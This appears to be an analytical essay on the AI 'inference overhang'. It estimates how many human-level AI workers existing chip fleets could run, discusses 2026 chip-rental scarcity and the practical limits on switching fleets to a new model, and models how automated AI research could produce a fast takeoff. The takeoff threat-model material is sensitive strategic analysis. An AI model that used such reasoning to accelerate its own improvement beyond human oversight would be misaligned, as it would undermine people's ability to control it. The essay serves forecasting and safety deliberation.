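A lower price doesn't always mean a fleet can run more workers. Competition can force a company to accept a smaller profit, and new chips can make computation cheaper, but neither lets the chips already installed do more. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for a new level of performance, which may explain part of the very fast early decline in price. Another of their readers asked how much of the decline came from AI companies selling at a loss.

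To separate these effects, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open-weight models, which many companies can sell, so profit margins should be small. After they also removed the effect of cheaper hardware, the remaining decline was about 3-fold a year, which is their estimate of how quickly better methods reduce the computation needed for a given result. At that rate, better methods would take 4.2 years to offset a 100-fold premium if the fleet stayed the same size.

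But fleets are also growing. If inference capacity kept growing at the 4.6-fold annual rate that Epoch AI estimated, and efficiency also tripled each year, the number of human-level workers a company could run would rise about 14-fold a year. A company that could run 70,000 when the first model arrived could run about 260,000 after six months, 1 million after a year and 13 million after two years. It would pass 7 million, the number it would have had at the start without the premium, after about 21 months. By then its fleet would have grown more than 14-fold, and each worker would need about a seventh of the original computation.

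This growth would be extraordinarily fast, though it would not all happen on the first day. It would probably come in steps as new models appeared, and the first workers might speed it up by making their successors more efficient, as discussed in *What a sudden increase in AI workers could speed up*. The best models would also keep improving in the meantime. By the time human-level workers needed little enough computing power for the fleet to run them in large numbers, its owner might be able to use the same chips to run fewer systems that were well beyond human level.

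## Whether a busy fleet can be switched to new work

The estimates of how many workers a fleet could run assume that its owner can give every chip to the new model, but most of the chips are already serving paying customers. The word "overhang" suggests unused chips, so a busy fleet may not seem to be an overhang.

Whether a fleet can be switched to new work depends on what stops its chips from being reassigned. Some chips are idle. Many are busy, but more valuable work could replace what they are doing. Others are hard to reassign, however valuable the new work is, because a contract, a law or the hardware's design restricts their use.

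### Idle, busy and tied-down chips

A company needs enough chips to serve its customers in the busiest hours, so it has spare chips the rest of the time. In spring 2026, Anthropic lowered usage limits at peak hours and gave customers incentives to work at other times, according to Epoch AI. If a fleet is full for eight hours a day and three-quarters full for the other sixteen, a sixth of its daily capacity goes unused. Copies of a human-level model could use this capacity for research without slowing service to customers.

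Some companies have also rented more chips than they need. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* cites brokers who say AI startups are quietly looking for ways out of such rental commitments.

Busy capacity can also form an overhang if a better use can take it over quickly. For example, Newman notes in Second Thoughts that before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, chip factories were making close to 100 million graphics processors a year, mostly for video games. The factories could switch to AI chips once AI companies wanted them, and the world's AI computing capacity has grown about a thousandfold since the start of 2022. That growth took years because the factories had to make new chips. Loading a new model onto chips that are already running takes far less time.

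Contracts mostly affect who can make the switch. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the largest rentals are four- or five-year leases, signed by AI developers for clusters of at least 50 or 100 megawatts. A 100-megawatt cluster holds about 48,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. A developer with such a lease can run a human-level model on the chips at once, while a rival without one may have to wait for a lease to end or find a tenant who will sublet. Long leases therefore concentrate the overhang in a few companies without making it much smaller.

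Laws can prevent chips from being switched to new work or free them for it. Parekh (2026) says in *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine* that new US rules stop Chinese AI companies from using advanced chips in Southeast Asian data centres, which may leave more chips for American developers.

Hardware is a more lasting obstacle, because chips aren't interchangeable. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* tracks the prices that 75 providers post. Between October 2024 and November 2026, the median hourly price for the newest group of chips rose from $2.12 to $5.45. For chips released from 2020 to 2023 it rose only from $1.35 to $1.60, and for older ones it fell from $1.77 to $1.06. The mix of listings changes from month to month, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that many customers can't easily use older chips instead. A fleet's size in H100-equivalents can therefore overstate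 how much of it would suit a large new model.

### How scarce computing power was in 2026

Computing power was very hard to find in early 2026. SemiAnalysis reported that the price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Providers had no chips of any type left to rent on demand, and customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online before August or September. Epoch AI estimated that rental prices across the market had risen about 30 percent by May.

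Epoch AI also compared the 3.4-fold annual growth in the world's inference capacity with growth in demand. The number of tokens Google processed had grown about tenfold in a year, and so had the total for all providers, according to an outside estimate. If demand for a fixed model at a fixed price really grew that fast, it would almost triple relative to supply every year.

Those token counts are weak evidence of a shortage, though, because they include only tokens that companies had enough chips to process. If capacity for a fixed model grew only 3.4-fold, the rest of the growth must have come from smaller models, better software or chips that had been idle.

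The timing of a shortage is also very uncertain because Epoch AI's estimates of demand span a wide range. It calculated that software engineers who use AI every day would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens per second if they all used it as heavily as staff at Meta or Apple. The world's Blackwell chips could supply about 6 billion per second with prompts of 25,000 tokens. At the growth rates above, demand from these engineers alone would catch up with that supply in five months to three years. With prompts of 128,000 tokens, the chips could supply only 500 million per second, so the top of the demand range was already eight times what they could supply.

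Rental prices are better evidence, and they kept rising into the autumn. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) reported that an H100 cost $3.28 an hour in early September on an index kept by the trading platform Ornn, 22 percent more than a month before. Companies that couldn't get enough newer chips had apparently gone back to the H100, a 2022 model. This suggests that older chips can replace newer ones for some work, though Sarı's figures show that they can't for all of it.

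The chip rental market began to weaken in November. SpaceX cut its rent for small clusters of Blackwell chips by up to 35 percent, and Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 older H200s, according to 自由時報's *SpaceX傳大砍輝達Blackwell GPU租金 最高降35％、Anthropic不再續租5萬顆H200* (2026). The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described "a sudden overhang of supply", using "overhang" in its ordinary commercial sense of excess supply.

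The change is smaller than the headlines suggest. SpaceX's small customers now pay $10 to $12 per chip-hour instead of $15 or more, but Parekh says large customers such as Anthropic and Google were already paying about the lower price. The H200s that Anthropic is giving up equal about 4 percent of the fleet it had at the end of 2025. In the last week of November, the hourly rent for Nvidia's B200 rose 4.7 percent to $9.52, while the B300's fell 5.7 percent to $10.85, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

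Idle capacity may grow. In June, JPMorgan forecast that AI chip shipments would rise from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027. If customers don't want that much computing power at current prices, a developer with a human-level model could rent chips more easily in 2027 than it could have in the spring of 2026.

### What a developer would give up

High prices during the 2026 chip shortage show that chips are busy with valuable work, so a developer that moved its fleet to research would lose a lot of revenue. But it may need to move only a small part of the fleet.

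Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips could do the work of about 20 million researchers. Five percent of those chips would do the work of a million, many times the number of people who now work on the most advanced AI. OpenAI spent about $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, so 5 percent would cost roughly $800 million a year, or $800 for each researcher's worth of work. If customers would have paid three times what the chips cost, the developer would give up about $2,400 per researcher's worth of work, which would still be cheap after any plausible rise in chip prices.

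Customers might not notice if a developer put more chips into research. A fleet that quadruples in a year, as OpenAI's did in 2025, grows by 5 percent in about two weeks. The developer could use all the new chips from those two weeks for research instead of taking chips away from customers.

The cost is much more serious if the first human-level models are expensive to run. If they cost 100 times as much to run, the same 5 percent of the fleet would do the work of only 10,000 people, and the developer would forgo about $240,000 per worker. Doing the work of a million people would take five times the whole fleet. SemiAnalysis also thinks AI tools return 5 to 10 times what they cost, so rents could rise a long way before customers gave up their chips. If customers would pay ten times the cost of the chips, the developer would forgo about $800,000 per worker, more than an expert at $300 an hour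 earns in a full working year.

Revenue also pays for future chips. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. If a company growing that fast turns a customer away for a month, it can lose years of that customer's business. It also needs the growth to persuade investors and lenders to pay for its data centres. It might therefore decide that even very good researchers weren't worth taking a large part of the fleet away from customers.

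Scarcity wouldn't stop the developer from running a human-level model on the chips that serve customers, however. Customers would presumably want the better model too, and the developer could charge more for it. High prices affect how the new labour is divided between AI research and other work. The copies working for customers could still change the economy quickly, even if they did little to improve AI.

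### How the switch would work

Copying the weights takes little time. A 400-gigabit network link carries 50 gigabytes per second, so it could deliver the 5 terabytes of a 10-trillion-weight model to a rack of chips in 100 seconds. If each loaded rack then sent the weights to another, the number of loaded racks would double each round, and 16 rounds, or about 27 minutes, would reach all 48,000 Blackwell racks sold by the end of 2025. Links between data centres are often slower and busier, but even if copying took a hundred times as long, it would finish in about two days. A developer worried about theft might still keep the weights at a few well-guarded sites, which would leave much of its fleet on older models.

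Memory is a bigger problem. A standard server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes, so the weights alone would fill about eight servers, and the copies would need more for their working memory. The servers would also have to exchange data for every token over links much slower than those inside a rack. A rack of 72 GB200s has 13.4 terabytes and could hold the weights with more than 8 terabytes to spare.

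Older servers could still run the model in large groups. The Chinese company DeepSeek ran its V3 model on groups of 40 servers (320 chips per group), so such arrangements can work well. But the output per chip might be lower, and engineers would need time to tune the software. A developer that uses several makes of chip, as Anthropic does, has to tune it for each one. The work is easier if the new model has the same basic design as the old one.

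Some hardware that developers can't use efficiently for training could still add to an inference overhang. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, before the rental, SpaceX had trouble with delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect the data centre to its other sites. A training run spread over several data centres needs fast connections between them, but separate copies of a finished model hardly need to communicate.

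Safety testing can take longer than the technical work. Before releasing a model, developers check whether it would help with threats such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, then add safeguards. They can limit access in the meantime. In November 2026, Anthropic released one model as both Claude Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards and is open to everyone, and Claude Mythos 5.2, which lacks those safeguards and is only for authorized organizations. Gangwar (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics*, adds that government directives have forced Anthropic to withdraw earlier Fable and Mythos models.

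A developer may still be able to use a model internally while the model is being tested or is banned from public access. It could run thousands of copies on its own research while customers waited. Its safety rules and the scope of any government order would determine whether it could use the whole fleet this way.

Customers would slow the switch somewhat. Many have built software around a particular model and need time to test its replacement, so developers usually keep old models running for a while. Developers may also have promised large customers a certain amount of service. But Anthropic's peak-hour limits show that a developer can quickly reduce what it gives other customers. A developer could also move simple requests to smaller models, which Epoch AI expects to happen in a shortage anyway.

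Recent releases suggest that a developer can offer a new model almost everywhere at once. According to Vonk (2026), *Claude Fable 5.2 is out*, Fable 5.2 became available on Anthropic's own services and on the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft the day it was announced. Vonk doesn't say how quickly customers moved to it, so it may have been available without running on most of the fleet.

Fable 5.2 was also an easy case, because it probably doesn't need much more computation per token than the model it replaced. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 writes up to 30 percent faster than its predecessor and costs 20 percent less per token. Competition may explain part of the price cut, since *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models* (Forlini, 2026) describes a price war. A model that needed ten times as much computation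 per token could serve only a tenth of the traffic on the same chips. Its developer would have to limit its use or charge far more until new chips arrived.

### What the old models were already doing

When a better model takes over a fleet, the old models' work stops, so the fleet gains only the difference between what the new and old models can do with the same chips. Those chips were already running models that wrote software, answered questions and helped with research, so the fleet wouldn't gain 20 million workers even if the switch took a single day. If successive models differ only slightly, the fleet never makes a sudden jump, no matter how large it is.

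This is a more serious problem for the overhang argument than contracts or loading times, which at most delay the switch. How serious it is depends on how the gap in ability affects useful work. A small gap can matter a great deal if people have to do everything the old model can't.

Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers and enough chips to do the work of a million. If AI can do 90 percent of a researcher's job, each person can do the remaining 10 percent of ten jobs, which gives the company the output of 10,000 researchers. More chips won't raise output, because the people have no time left. If a new model can also do the last 10 percent, output can rise to that of a million researchers.

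| Share of the job that AI can do | Output, in researchers | Increase when a new model can do all of it |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 2,000 | 500-fold |
| 90 percent | 10,000 | 100-fold |
| 99 percent | 100,000 | 10-fold |
| 99.9 percent | 1,000,000 | None |

In the 90 percent case, the company's research would need only 1 percent of the chips. Even if other work, such as answering customers' questions, kept the rest fully busy, the fleet would still hold an overhang of researchers. Weaker models remove this overhang only if they take over nearly all of the job before a human-level model arrives.

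The example assumes, too strictly, that AI contributes nothing to the last part of the job until it can do that part as well as a person. But a weaker model may manage a hard task by trying it hundreds of times, or people may change the job so they need the hard part less often.

### Many mediocre AIs first

*Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs* (Finnveden, 2023) argues that large numbers of weaker AIs would fill the gap this way. It starts from the same calculation as *Why a training run leaves enough hardware for many copies*, using 20 training tokens per weight.

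Finnveden used it to estimate the minimum number of copies of a human-level AI that the world's chips could run. In 2023 the world's AI chips could perform about 4 × 10^21 FLOP per second, and Finnveden assumed that people would want to use at least a quarter of that for human-level AI. The largest model that this quarter could train in a year would have about 11 trillion weights. It would be the hardest to run in large numbers, because smaller models need less computation per token. After training, the same chips could generate about 23 million tokens per second, enough for roughly 500,000 copies at 50 tokens per second each.

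The minimum grows with the square root of the available computing power. The stock of chips running at the end of 2026 probably has 10 to 20 times the computing power Finnveden assumed, which raises the minimum to about 70 to 100 million tokens per second. Finnveden acknowledged that memory limits or more efficient learning could lower the minimum.

If 30,000 people work on advanced AI, 23 million tokens per second is about 770 for each of them, even if they work around the clock. AI could therefore match all their work once each token did as much as a researcher does in 1/770 of a second. By the time a token did as much as a researcher does in a full second, AI would already be doing hundreds of times as much research as people. So the first AIs to do more research than people would individually be much less capable than a good researcher. They would make up for it by thinking for a long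 time, dividing work into small pieces, and producing many possible solutions before choosing one.

On this view, a fleet makes the arrival of human-level AI less sudden. The more copies a company can run, the less capable each one has to be to matter, so the effects begin earlier. Finnveden also thought that people could supervise such AIs fairly easily, because a single step of their work would rarely involve an insight that a person couldn't follow, but expected much more capable AIs to come soon afterward.

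The argument assumes, as Finnveden says in a note, that numbers or speed can compensate for a lack of intelligence. If they can't, people will do most AI research until a model is good enough, and then AI will overtake them by a huge margin. Finnveden also thought that AI might automate one task after another, with models contributing little to tasks they do worse than people. The company in the table is an extreme version of this.

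Experience in 2026 gives each side some support. Agents that work for a long time, divide up tasks and check many attempts are now widely used, as Finnveden expected. But quantity has only partly made up for quality. OpenAI's 10 trillion tokens a day come to about 116 million per second, or nearly 4,000 per second for each of 30,000 researchers. If quantity were enough, that should have gone a long way toward replacing those researchers, but OpenAI's agents still needed people's help with many of their longer tasks.

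### Small steps and large ones

The pace of releases in 2026 favours a gradual change. Fable 5.2 came out two months after Fable 5.1. Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines the results of many benchmarks, also shows fairly modest steps. GPT-5.5, from April 2026, scored about 8 points higher than GPT-5, from August 2025. This is about 1 point a month, or 2 points between models released two months apart.

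An index point doesn't correspond to a fixed share of a job, so these figures can't show how much each release adds to a fleet's output. If every release halved the share of the job that people still had to do, the company in the table would double its research output every two months, and the automated share would rise from 90 to 99.9 percent in about 13 months. That would be extremely fast for a company, but its managers and the government would see several doublings along the way. If every release removed nine-tenths of the remaining human work, the same rise would take only four months.

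A single release can also bring a large jump. AI might be of little use for work that needs several abilities at once until it has all of them, so that work could change as abruptly as the cost of solving FrontierMath problems did. A completely new method could have a similar effect, as *Whether early investment removes one overhang and creates another* discusses.

Delays between releases would make the steps larger. If a government or a developer kept new models out of use for a year while research on them continued, the fleet would keep running old ones. The first model after the delay would bring as much improvement as six releases spaced two months apart. If each of those releases would have doubled the company's research output, that output would rise from the work of 10,000 researchers to that of 640,000 in one step.

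## What a sudden increase in AI workers could speed up

Epoch AI's median estimate for OpenAI in 2025 was seven million AI workers, which would add about 0.2 percent to a world workforce of roughly 3.5 billion. Epoch AI concluded that this was too few to cause explosive economic growth, even if each could fully replace a person. They could still disrupt particular occupations. An hour of debugging by a software engineer costs $50 to $100. When GPT-5 can do the same task, it costs $1 to $10, so employers would have a strong reason to switch.

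The same 7 million AI workers would matter far more in AI research. The leading AI companies together had about 10,000 employees, not all of them researchers, so the AI workers would outnumber human researchers by at least 700 to one. Any improvement the AI workers made to AI software could make them more capable or let more of them run on the same chips. The case for a sudden takeoff depends mainly on this feedback.

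### The feedback model

Chan and colleagues describe AI research with an equation that economists use for innovation in general:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the quality of AI software, dA/dt is how fast it improves, and E is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ measures how much extra labour helps. If λ is 1, doubling the labour doubles the rate of improvement. If λ is lower, some of the extra effort is wasted, for example because researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how much harder new improvements become as the software gets better.

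While people do the research, E grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does all of it, E grows with A. If the software becomes twice as efficient to run, a fixed fleet can run twice as many researchers. Chan and colleagues assume that gains in ability raise E in the same proportion, though they call this questionable. With E proportional to A, the growth rate of software quality becomes:

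(1/A) × dA/dt = c × A^(λ−β)

Here c is a constant that depends on the size of the fleet. If λ is larger than β, each improvement makes the next one come sooner. Chan and colleagues write this condition as r > 1, where r = λ/β. If r is below 1, progress slows over time, because the difficulty of finding improvements grows faster than the AI workforce.

The values for λ and β, 1.40 and 1.01, are averages of estimates that Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made in 2025 from the history of three subfields of AI research. They make r about 1.4. Every doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, so each doubling takes 76 percent as long as the one before. Better software currently doubles the efficiency of training about every 4.5 months. After full automation, the second doubling would take 3.4 months and the third 2.6 months. The pace would be ten times today's after 8.5 doublings,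 and nine doublings would take about 17 months. A year of progress at today's pace would then take five weeks.

The equation can't hold for much longer than that, because it implies infinitely many doublings within 19 months. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that economists have tested such models only on fields that grow by a few percent a year.

### How uncertain the estimates are

Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r for the three subfields run from 1.2 to 1.9, with 90 percent intervals of 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Two of the three intervals include values at which progress would slow down. Even if the estimates of r are right, the timing is uncertain, because halving both λ and β leaves r unchanged but the tenfold speed-up would then take about 32 months instead of 17.

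A cruder method, used in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), gives a lower value. It divides the growth rate of training efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Training efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so the ratio is about 1, the border between slowing down and speeding up.

These estimates may be too high for a fixed fleet. They come from years when computing power was growing very fast, and some of the progress attributed to researchers may have depended on that growth. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains in big training runs but only modest ones in small runs, so it would have looked less important if companies had been stuck with the same chips.

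On the other hand, most estimates leave out improvements made after the main training run, such as teaching a model to use tools. They also treat a better researcher as equal to some number of ordinary ones, although perhaps no number of mediocre researchers could replace a brilliant one. Ho and Whitfill measured labour by counting the people who had published papers in each subfield, which could bias the result in either direction. The estimates also measure how efficiently developers train models, while the size of an AI workforce depends on how efficiently they run them.

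### What a one-time increase could do

The 17-month calculation leaves out the jump in labour that an inference fleet could provide. In the calculation, progress starts at today's pace and accelerates only through feedback. If millions of AI researchers started work at once, progress would be faster from the beginning.

The estimate of 1.40 for λ is no guide to how much faster progress would be, because it implies, implausibly, that 100 times as many researchers would make progress 630 times as fast. If λ is instead 0.5 and β is 0.625, then r is 0.8 and full automation can't sustain an acceleration. A hundredfold increase in labour would still make progress ten times as fast at first. The pace would then fall, reaching five times the old pace after about five months. By then the software would be 256 times as efficient, an improvement that would have taken three years at the old pace.

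So a fast takeoff could happen even if r is not above 1. Grace's point that an overhang happens only once still holds, but if the fleet is big enough, that could be enough to produce several years of progress in a few months. This example leaves out the need for experiments and the limits on how far research can be divided up, both of which matter more when labour grows suddenly than when it grows slowly.

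### Researchers and experiments on the same chips

Researchers usually have to train models with a new training method to find out whether it works. On a fixed fleet, running more AI researchers leaves fewer chips for these experiments.

OpenAI used roughly 870,000 H100-equivalents for research at the end of 2025. If 1,000 researchers shared them, each would have 870. Running a million AI researchers would take only about 5 percent of OpenAI's whole fleet, but if they ran on the research chips, each would have about 0.8 of an H100-equivalent left for experiments. They would therefore have to learn a lot from very small tests or spend most of their time deciding which tests to run.

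Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, try to measure how well labour can replace computing power in AI research, using the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, researchers can make up for a shortage of experiments by designing and choosing them better. If σ is below 1, adding researchers without adding chips can increase research effort only up to a limit.

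The table shows what happens in their formula if labour grows 1,000-fold while computing power for experiments stays the same. It gives labour and computing power equal weight.

| Value of σ | Where the value comes from | Increase in research effort |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Whitfill and Wu's estimate if experiments must grow with the largest models | None |
| 0.5 | Illustration | 2-fold |
| 0.89 | Their main estimate with computing prices calculated differently | 16-fold |
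| 1 | Illustration | 32-fold |
| 2.58 | Their main estimate | 330-fold |

If σ is above 1, the condition for explosive growth is the same as Chan and colleagues', λ > β. If σ is exactly 1, only labour's share of λ counts. With equal weights, that share is 0.70 of the 1.40 total, well below the estimate of β. If σ is below 1, growth can become explosive only if improvements get so much easier to find as software gets better that human researchers could set off an explosion without help. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible.

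They estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of the choices OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over this period. For every 1 percent fall in its relative price, the companies increased computing power per employee by about 2.58 percent. Companies should behave this way if computing power and people are good replacements for each other.

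The result changes completely if useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the biggest training runs. If a company's research computing grows tenfold, but so does the computation needed to train its best model, the company can run no more of these experiments than before. Each one also costs more, even though computation itself is cheaper. In the data, the cost of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages, yet companies spent a growing share of their money on experiments, so they seem to have had no way to replace experiments with people. Under this assumption, the estimate is −0.10, which is impossible in theory but not statistically different from zero. More efficient algorithms wouldn't help either, since they make the largest training runs and the experiments cheaper by the same factor.

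The disagreement is therefore about how well small experiments predict large ones. If a test at a thousandth of full size is just as informative, a company can run a thousand times as many tests. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, but that other methods show their benefits only at large scale. AIs doing research might also learn to extrapolate better than people do, which would ease the compute limit without adding chips.

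Whitfill and Wu's data are too weak to settle this. They had no figures for research computing over time, so they assumed that each company's research computing was always a third of its training computing. That assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments, which the second version is supposed to study. It also conflicts with Epoch AI's estimate that experiments took most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, a share Cunningham and colleagues put at 90 percent. A constant error in the ratio would not matter, but a ratio that changed over the years could distort both results.

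The value of 0.89 is low enough to rule out endless acceleration on a fixed fleet, but it still allows a 16-fold increase in research effort. A shortage of chips for experiments could therefore stop an explosion eventually without preventing a large first jump.

AI companies have already begun to make this trade. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models for its own staff had grown 100-fold in six months. That share must have started below 1 percent, and Cunningham and colleagues think spending on running these models was probably still low compared with spending on people and experiments.

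AI systems doing research would take over chips that are already in use. In August, OpenAI restricted where staff could run its Astra model, and the computing power used for reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59 percent in a week. Work on other models took up about 85 percent of the freed computing power. To speed up research, an AI researcher would have to contribute more than the experiments it displaced.

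### Work that has to happen in order

More workers can't speed up steps that depend on each other. If a tenth of a project has to happen in sequence, even an unlimited number of workers can finish it at most ten times as fast. Chan and colleagues warn that the usual models may fail for extremely large amounts of labour, citing the economist Philip Trammell's July 2026 paper, *The bounded parallelizability of R&D*. Those models imply that infinite labour would bring infinite progress, even though some problems can't be solved until others have been.

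Tasks that only people can do create a similar limit, as in the earlier example of a company with 1,000 researchers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two effects of better technology: AI can do more research with each unit of computing power, and a smaller share of tasks needs a person. Only the second loosens the limit from human-only tasks.

A company can finish some sequences of tasks sooner by running fewer, faster copies of its AI. Estimates of how much this would speed up overall progress vary widely. Anthropic's staff reported being about four times as productive with Claude Mythos Preview, and the company thought that doubling overall progress would take a gain roughly ten times larger, or about 40-fold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that progress would double if researchers worked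 about five times as fast. If these relationships held at higher speeds, researchers who worked 100 times as fast would speed up progress about 7-fold by Redwood's guess and 2.4-fold by Anthropic's.

Researchers wait longest for training, which takes three months or more for some leading models. If software progress ran at ten times today's pace, efficiency would double about every two weeks, so by the end of a three-month training run, the methods used in it would be about a hundred times less efficient than the newest ones.

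Developers could respond with shorter training runs. If training became eight times as efficient, they could train an equally capable model in 11 days instead of 90 on the same chips. They could also keep training an existing model instead of starting again. Chan and colleagues mention both possibilities and say it is unclear how far either can go. Without shorter runs or further training of existing models, the last few doublings in the 17-month calculation couldn't happen on schedule, because no model would have been trained with the better methods yet.

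### What companies measured in 2026

AI already does a growing part of this research. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its agents had completed 46 percent of two- to four-hour research tasks without help in October, up from 23 percent in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75 percent of those that involved writing complex code to run models. This weakness matters for inference fleets because better code for running models is one of the quickest ways to fit more copies on the same chips.

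AI use has grown much faster than success. The median OpenAI researcher used about $600 of AI a day at list prices in mid-August and $2,400 in the November report, while the heaviest users reached $23,000. At Milkweed's figure of $6 for an hour of expert work, $2,400 a day would buy 400 hours of labour, or 50 eight-hour working days. But, as at Meta, heavy use is a poor guide to how much more work gets done.

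At Anthropic, the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August, according to Chan and colleagues. AI wrote more than 80 percent of the company's approved code by May. The difference between these figures is a good reason not to use AI's share of code as a measure of its share of research. If AI did 26 percent of the work and people worked at the same speed as before, the same staff could finish about 1.35 times as much.

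In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR tried to measure the overall effect, spending 11 weeks on the work with access to internal data on models, computing power and staff. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and AI assistance accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. On that estimate, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times the earlier one.

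The doubling is uncertain. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and including models from other companies lowers it to 1.4. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In August the company had said in a public document that the speed-up was "not yet by a factor of 2", but *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put it only just below 2.

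A doubling doesn't mean the feedback can already sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues calculate how strong the feedback would have to be for progress to speed up without more staff or computing power. Doubling the efficiency of training raises a model's score on Epoch AI's capabilities index by about 4.5 points. If r is about 1, each point must make AI research at least 15 percent more productive to reach that threshold. Cunningham and colleagues use engineers' reports of how much AI helps them to estimate that the gain has been about 9 percent per point since coding agents appeared, and that it is rising. With Chan and colleagues' r of 1.4, the threshold would be about 11 percent.

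They also warn that AI may improve quickly at work with results that a computer can check, such as making code faster, without improving as much at other professional work. Some of these gains also have low limits. If a piece of code already uses half of a chip's capacity, no researcher can make it more than twice as fast. AI research could therefore speed up for a while, then slow down before it produced a human-level model.

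The 2026 figures show companies adding AI labour in large steps, close together. Between March and August, the ratio of AI-completed work to other work at Anthropic rose from 1:99 to 26:74, doubling about once a month. If that continued, AI would complete 90 percent of the work by about January 2027 and 99.9 percent by July. But two measurements are a weak basis for a trend, and the remaining tasks are probably the hardest, so growth could be much slower.

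If the trend held and the company had enough chips, the same staff could do ten times as much research work with AI as without it in January, and 1,000 times as much in July. The increase would be continuous, but most of the new labour would arrive within about six months.

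## Whether early investment removes one overhang and creates another

Years of heavy investment in AI shrink the spending overhang, but they also pay for chips that a human-level model could use immediately. Forecasters disagree about which effect matters more for takeoff, and the answer depends largely on whether the extra chips also make human-level AI arrive sooner.

### Why early spending might make change gradual

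Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated takeoff at length in writing. Christiano estimated that research spending was about $10 billion a year for AI and $100 billion for computer hardware, and he expected trillions before AI overtook people. He argued that sudden leaps are easiest in neglected fields. Go programs improved very quickly once a large DeepMind team took over from individual programmers, but nobody could do the same in an industry that had already invested trillions.

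Christiano also said he would move toward Yudkowsky's view, in which a dangerous AI could appear with little warning, if research spending jumped from a total of $100 billion over all of history to $1 trillion in a single year.

Yudkowsky thought that such heavy spending was close to ruled out, because regulation would stop AI from earning the profits that would attract investment. So far, Christiano has been right about the money. Going from $10 billion in 2021 to nearly $1 trillion in 2026 means growth of about 2.5-fold a year. One figure is for research and the other for chips and data centres, but the growth doesn't look like the one-year jump he described.

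Yudkowsky's other main objection still applies even with higher spending. He argued that a smooth change can have abrupt effects when it crosses a threshold. In a nuclear pile, the chain reaction dies out if each fission causes 0.999 more on average, and grows exponentially if it causes 1.001. He also imagined a project that finds the last piece of general intelligence and then builds a version 100 times larger by adding 100 times as many processors. Years of heavy investment would make that easier, because the processors would already exist.

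In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), Altman gave the overhang as a reason to build AI soon. He thought an early arrival was more likely to lead to a slow takeoff because there would be "less of a compute overhang". He didn't explain further, but the usual interpretation is that computing power keeps getting cheaper and more plentiful, so anyone who builds human-level AI later will have more of it to use. In the same post, OpenAI suggested that the most advanced developers might at some point have to agree to limit how fast they increase the computing power used to create new models.

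Hadshar and Lintz (2023), in *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, tried to state the best version of Altman's case, though neither fully accepted it. They thought the overhang was plausibly lower in 2023 than it would be later. A new computing technology, a burst of capital or a ban on large training runs could suddenly increase it. A leading developer might therefore do best to use up the available computing power immediately, even if this brought human-level AI closer.

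On this argument, losing time before takeoff would be worthwhile if it made takeoff last longer, because researchers could then test safety methods on very powerful systems and governments would have something concrete to regulate. If building AI a year sooner made takeoff six months longer, each month of takeoff would have to be at least twice as useful as a month of preparation beforehand. One reader objected that companies can't simply choose a slow takeoff, since the technology mostly determines the speed.

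Hadshar and Lintz were right that the overhang would grow. But the growth in chips came from developers pushing ahead as fast as they could, not from a delay. Their models attracted customers and investors, whose money paid for more chips. Altman's argument works best if the supply of chips grows independently of what AI developers do, but since 2023 it has grown largely because of them.

### Why more chips might make it sudden

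In February 2024, the Wall Street Journal reported that Altman was in talks with the United Arab Emirates and other investors about raising up to $7 trillion to build more AI chips. Critics pointed out that this conflicted with his argument of a year earlier, because more chip production would bring human-level AI closer and leave more hardware to run it on. OpenAI currently plans to spend about $750 billion, far less than $7 trillion.

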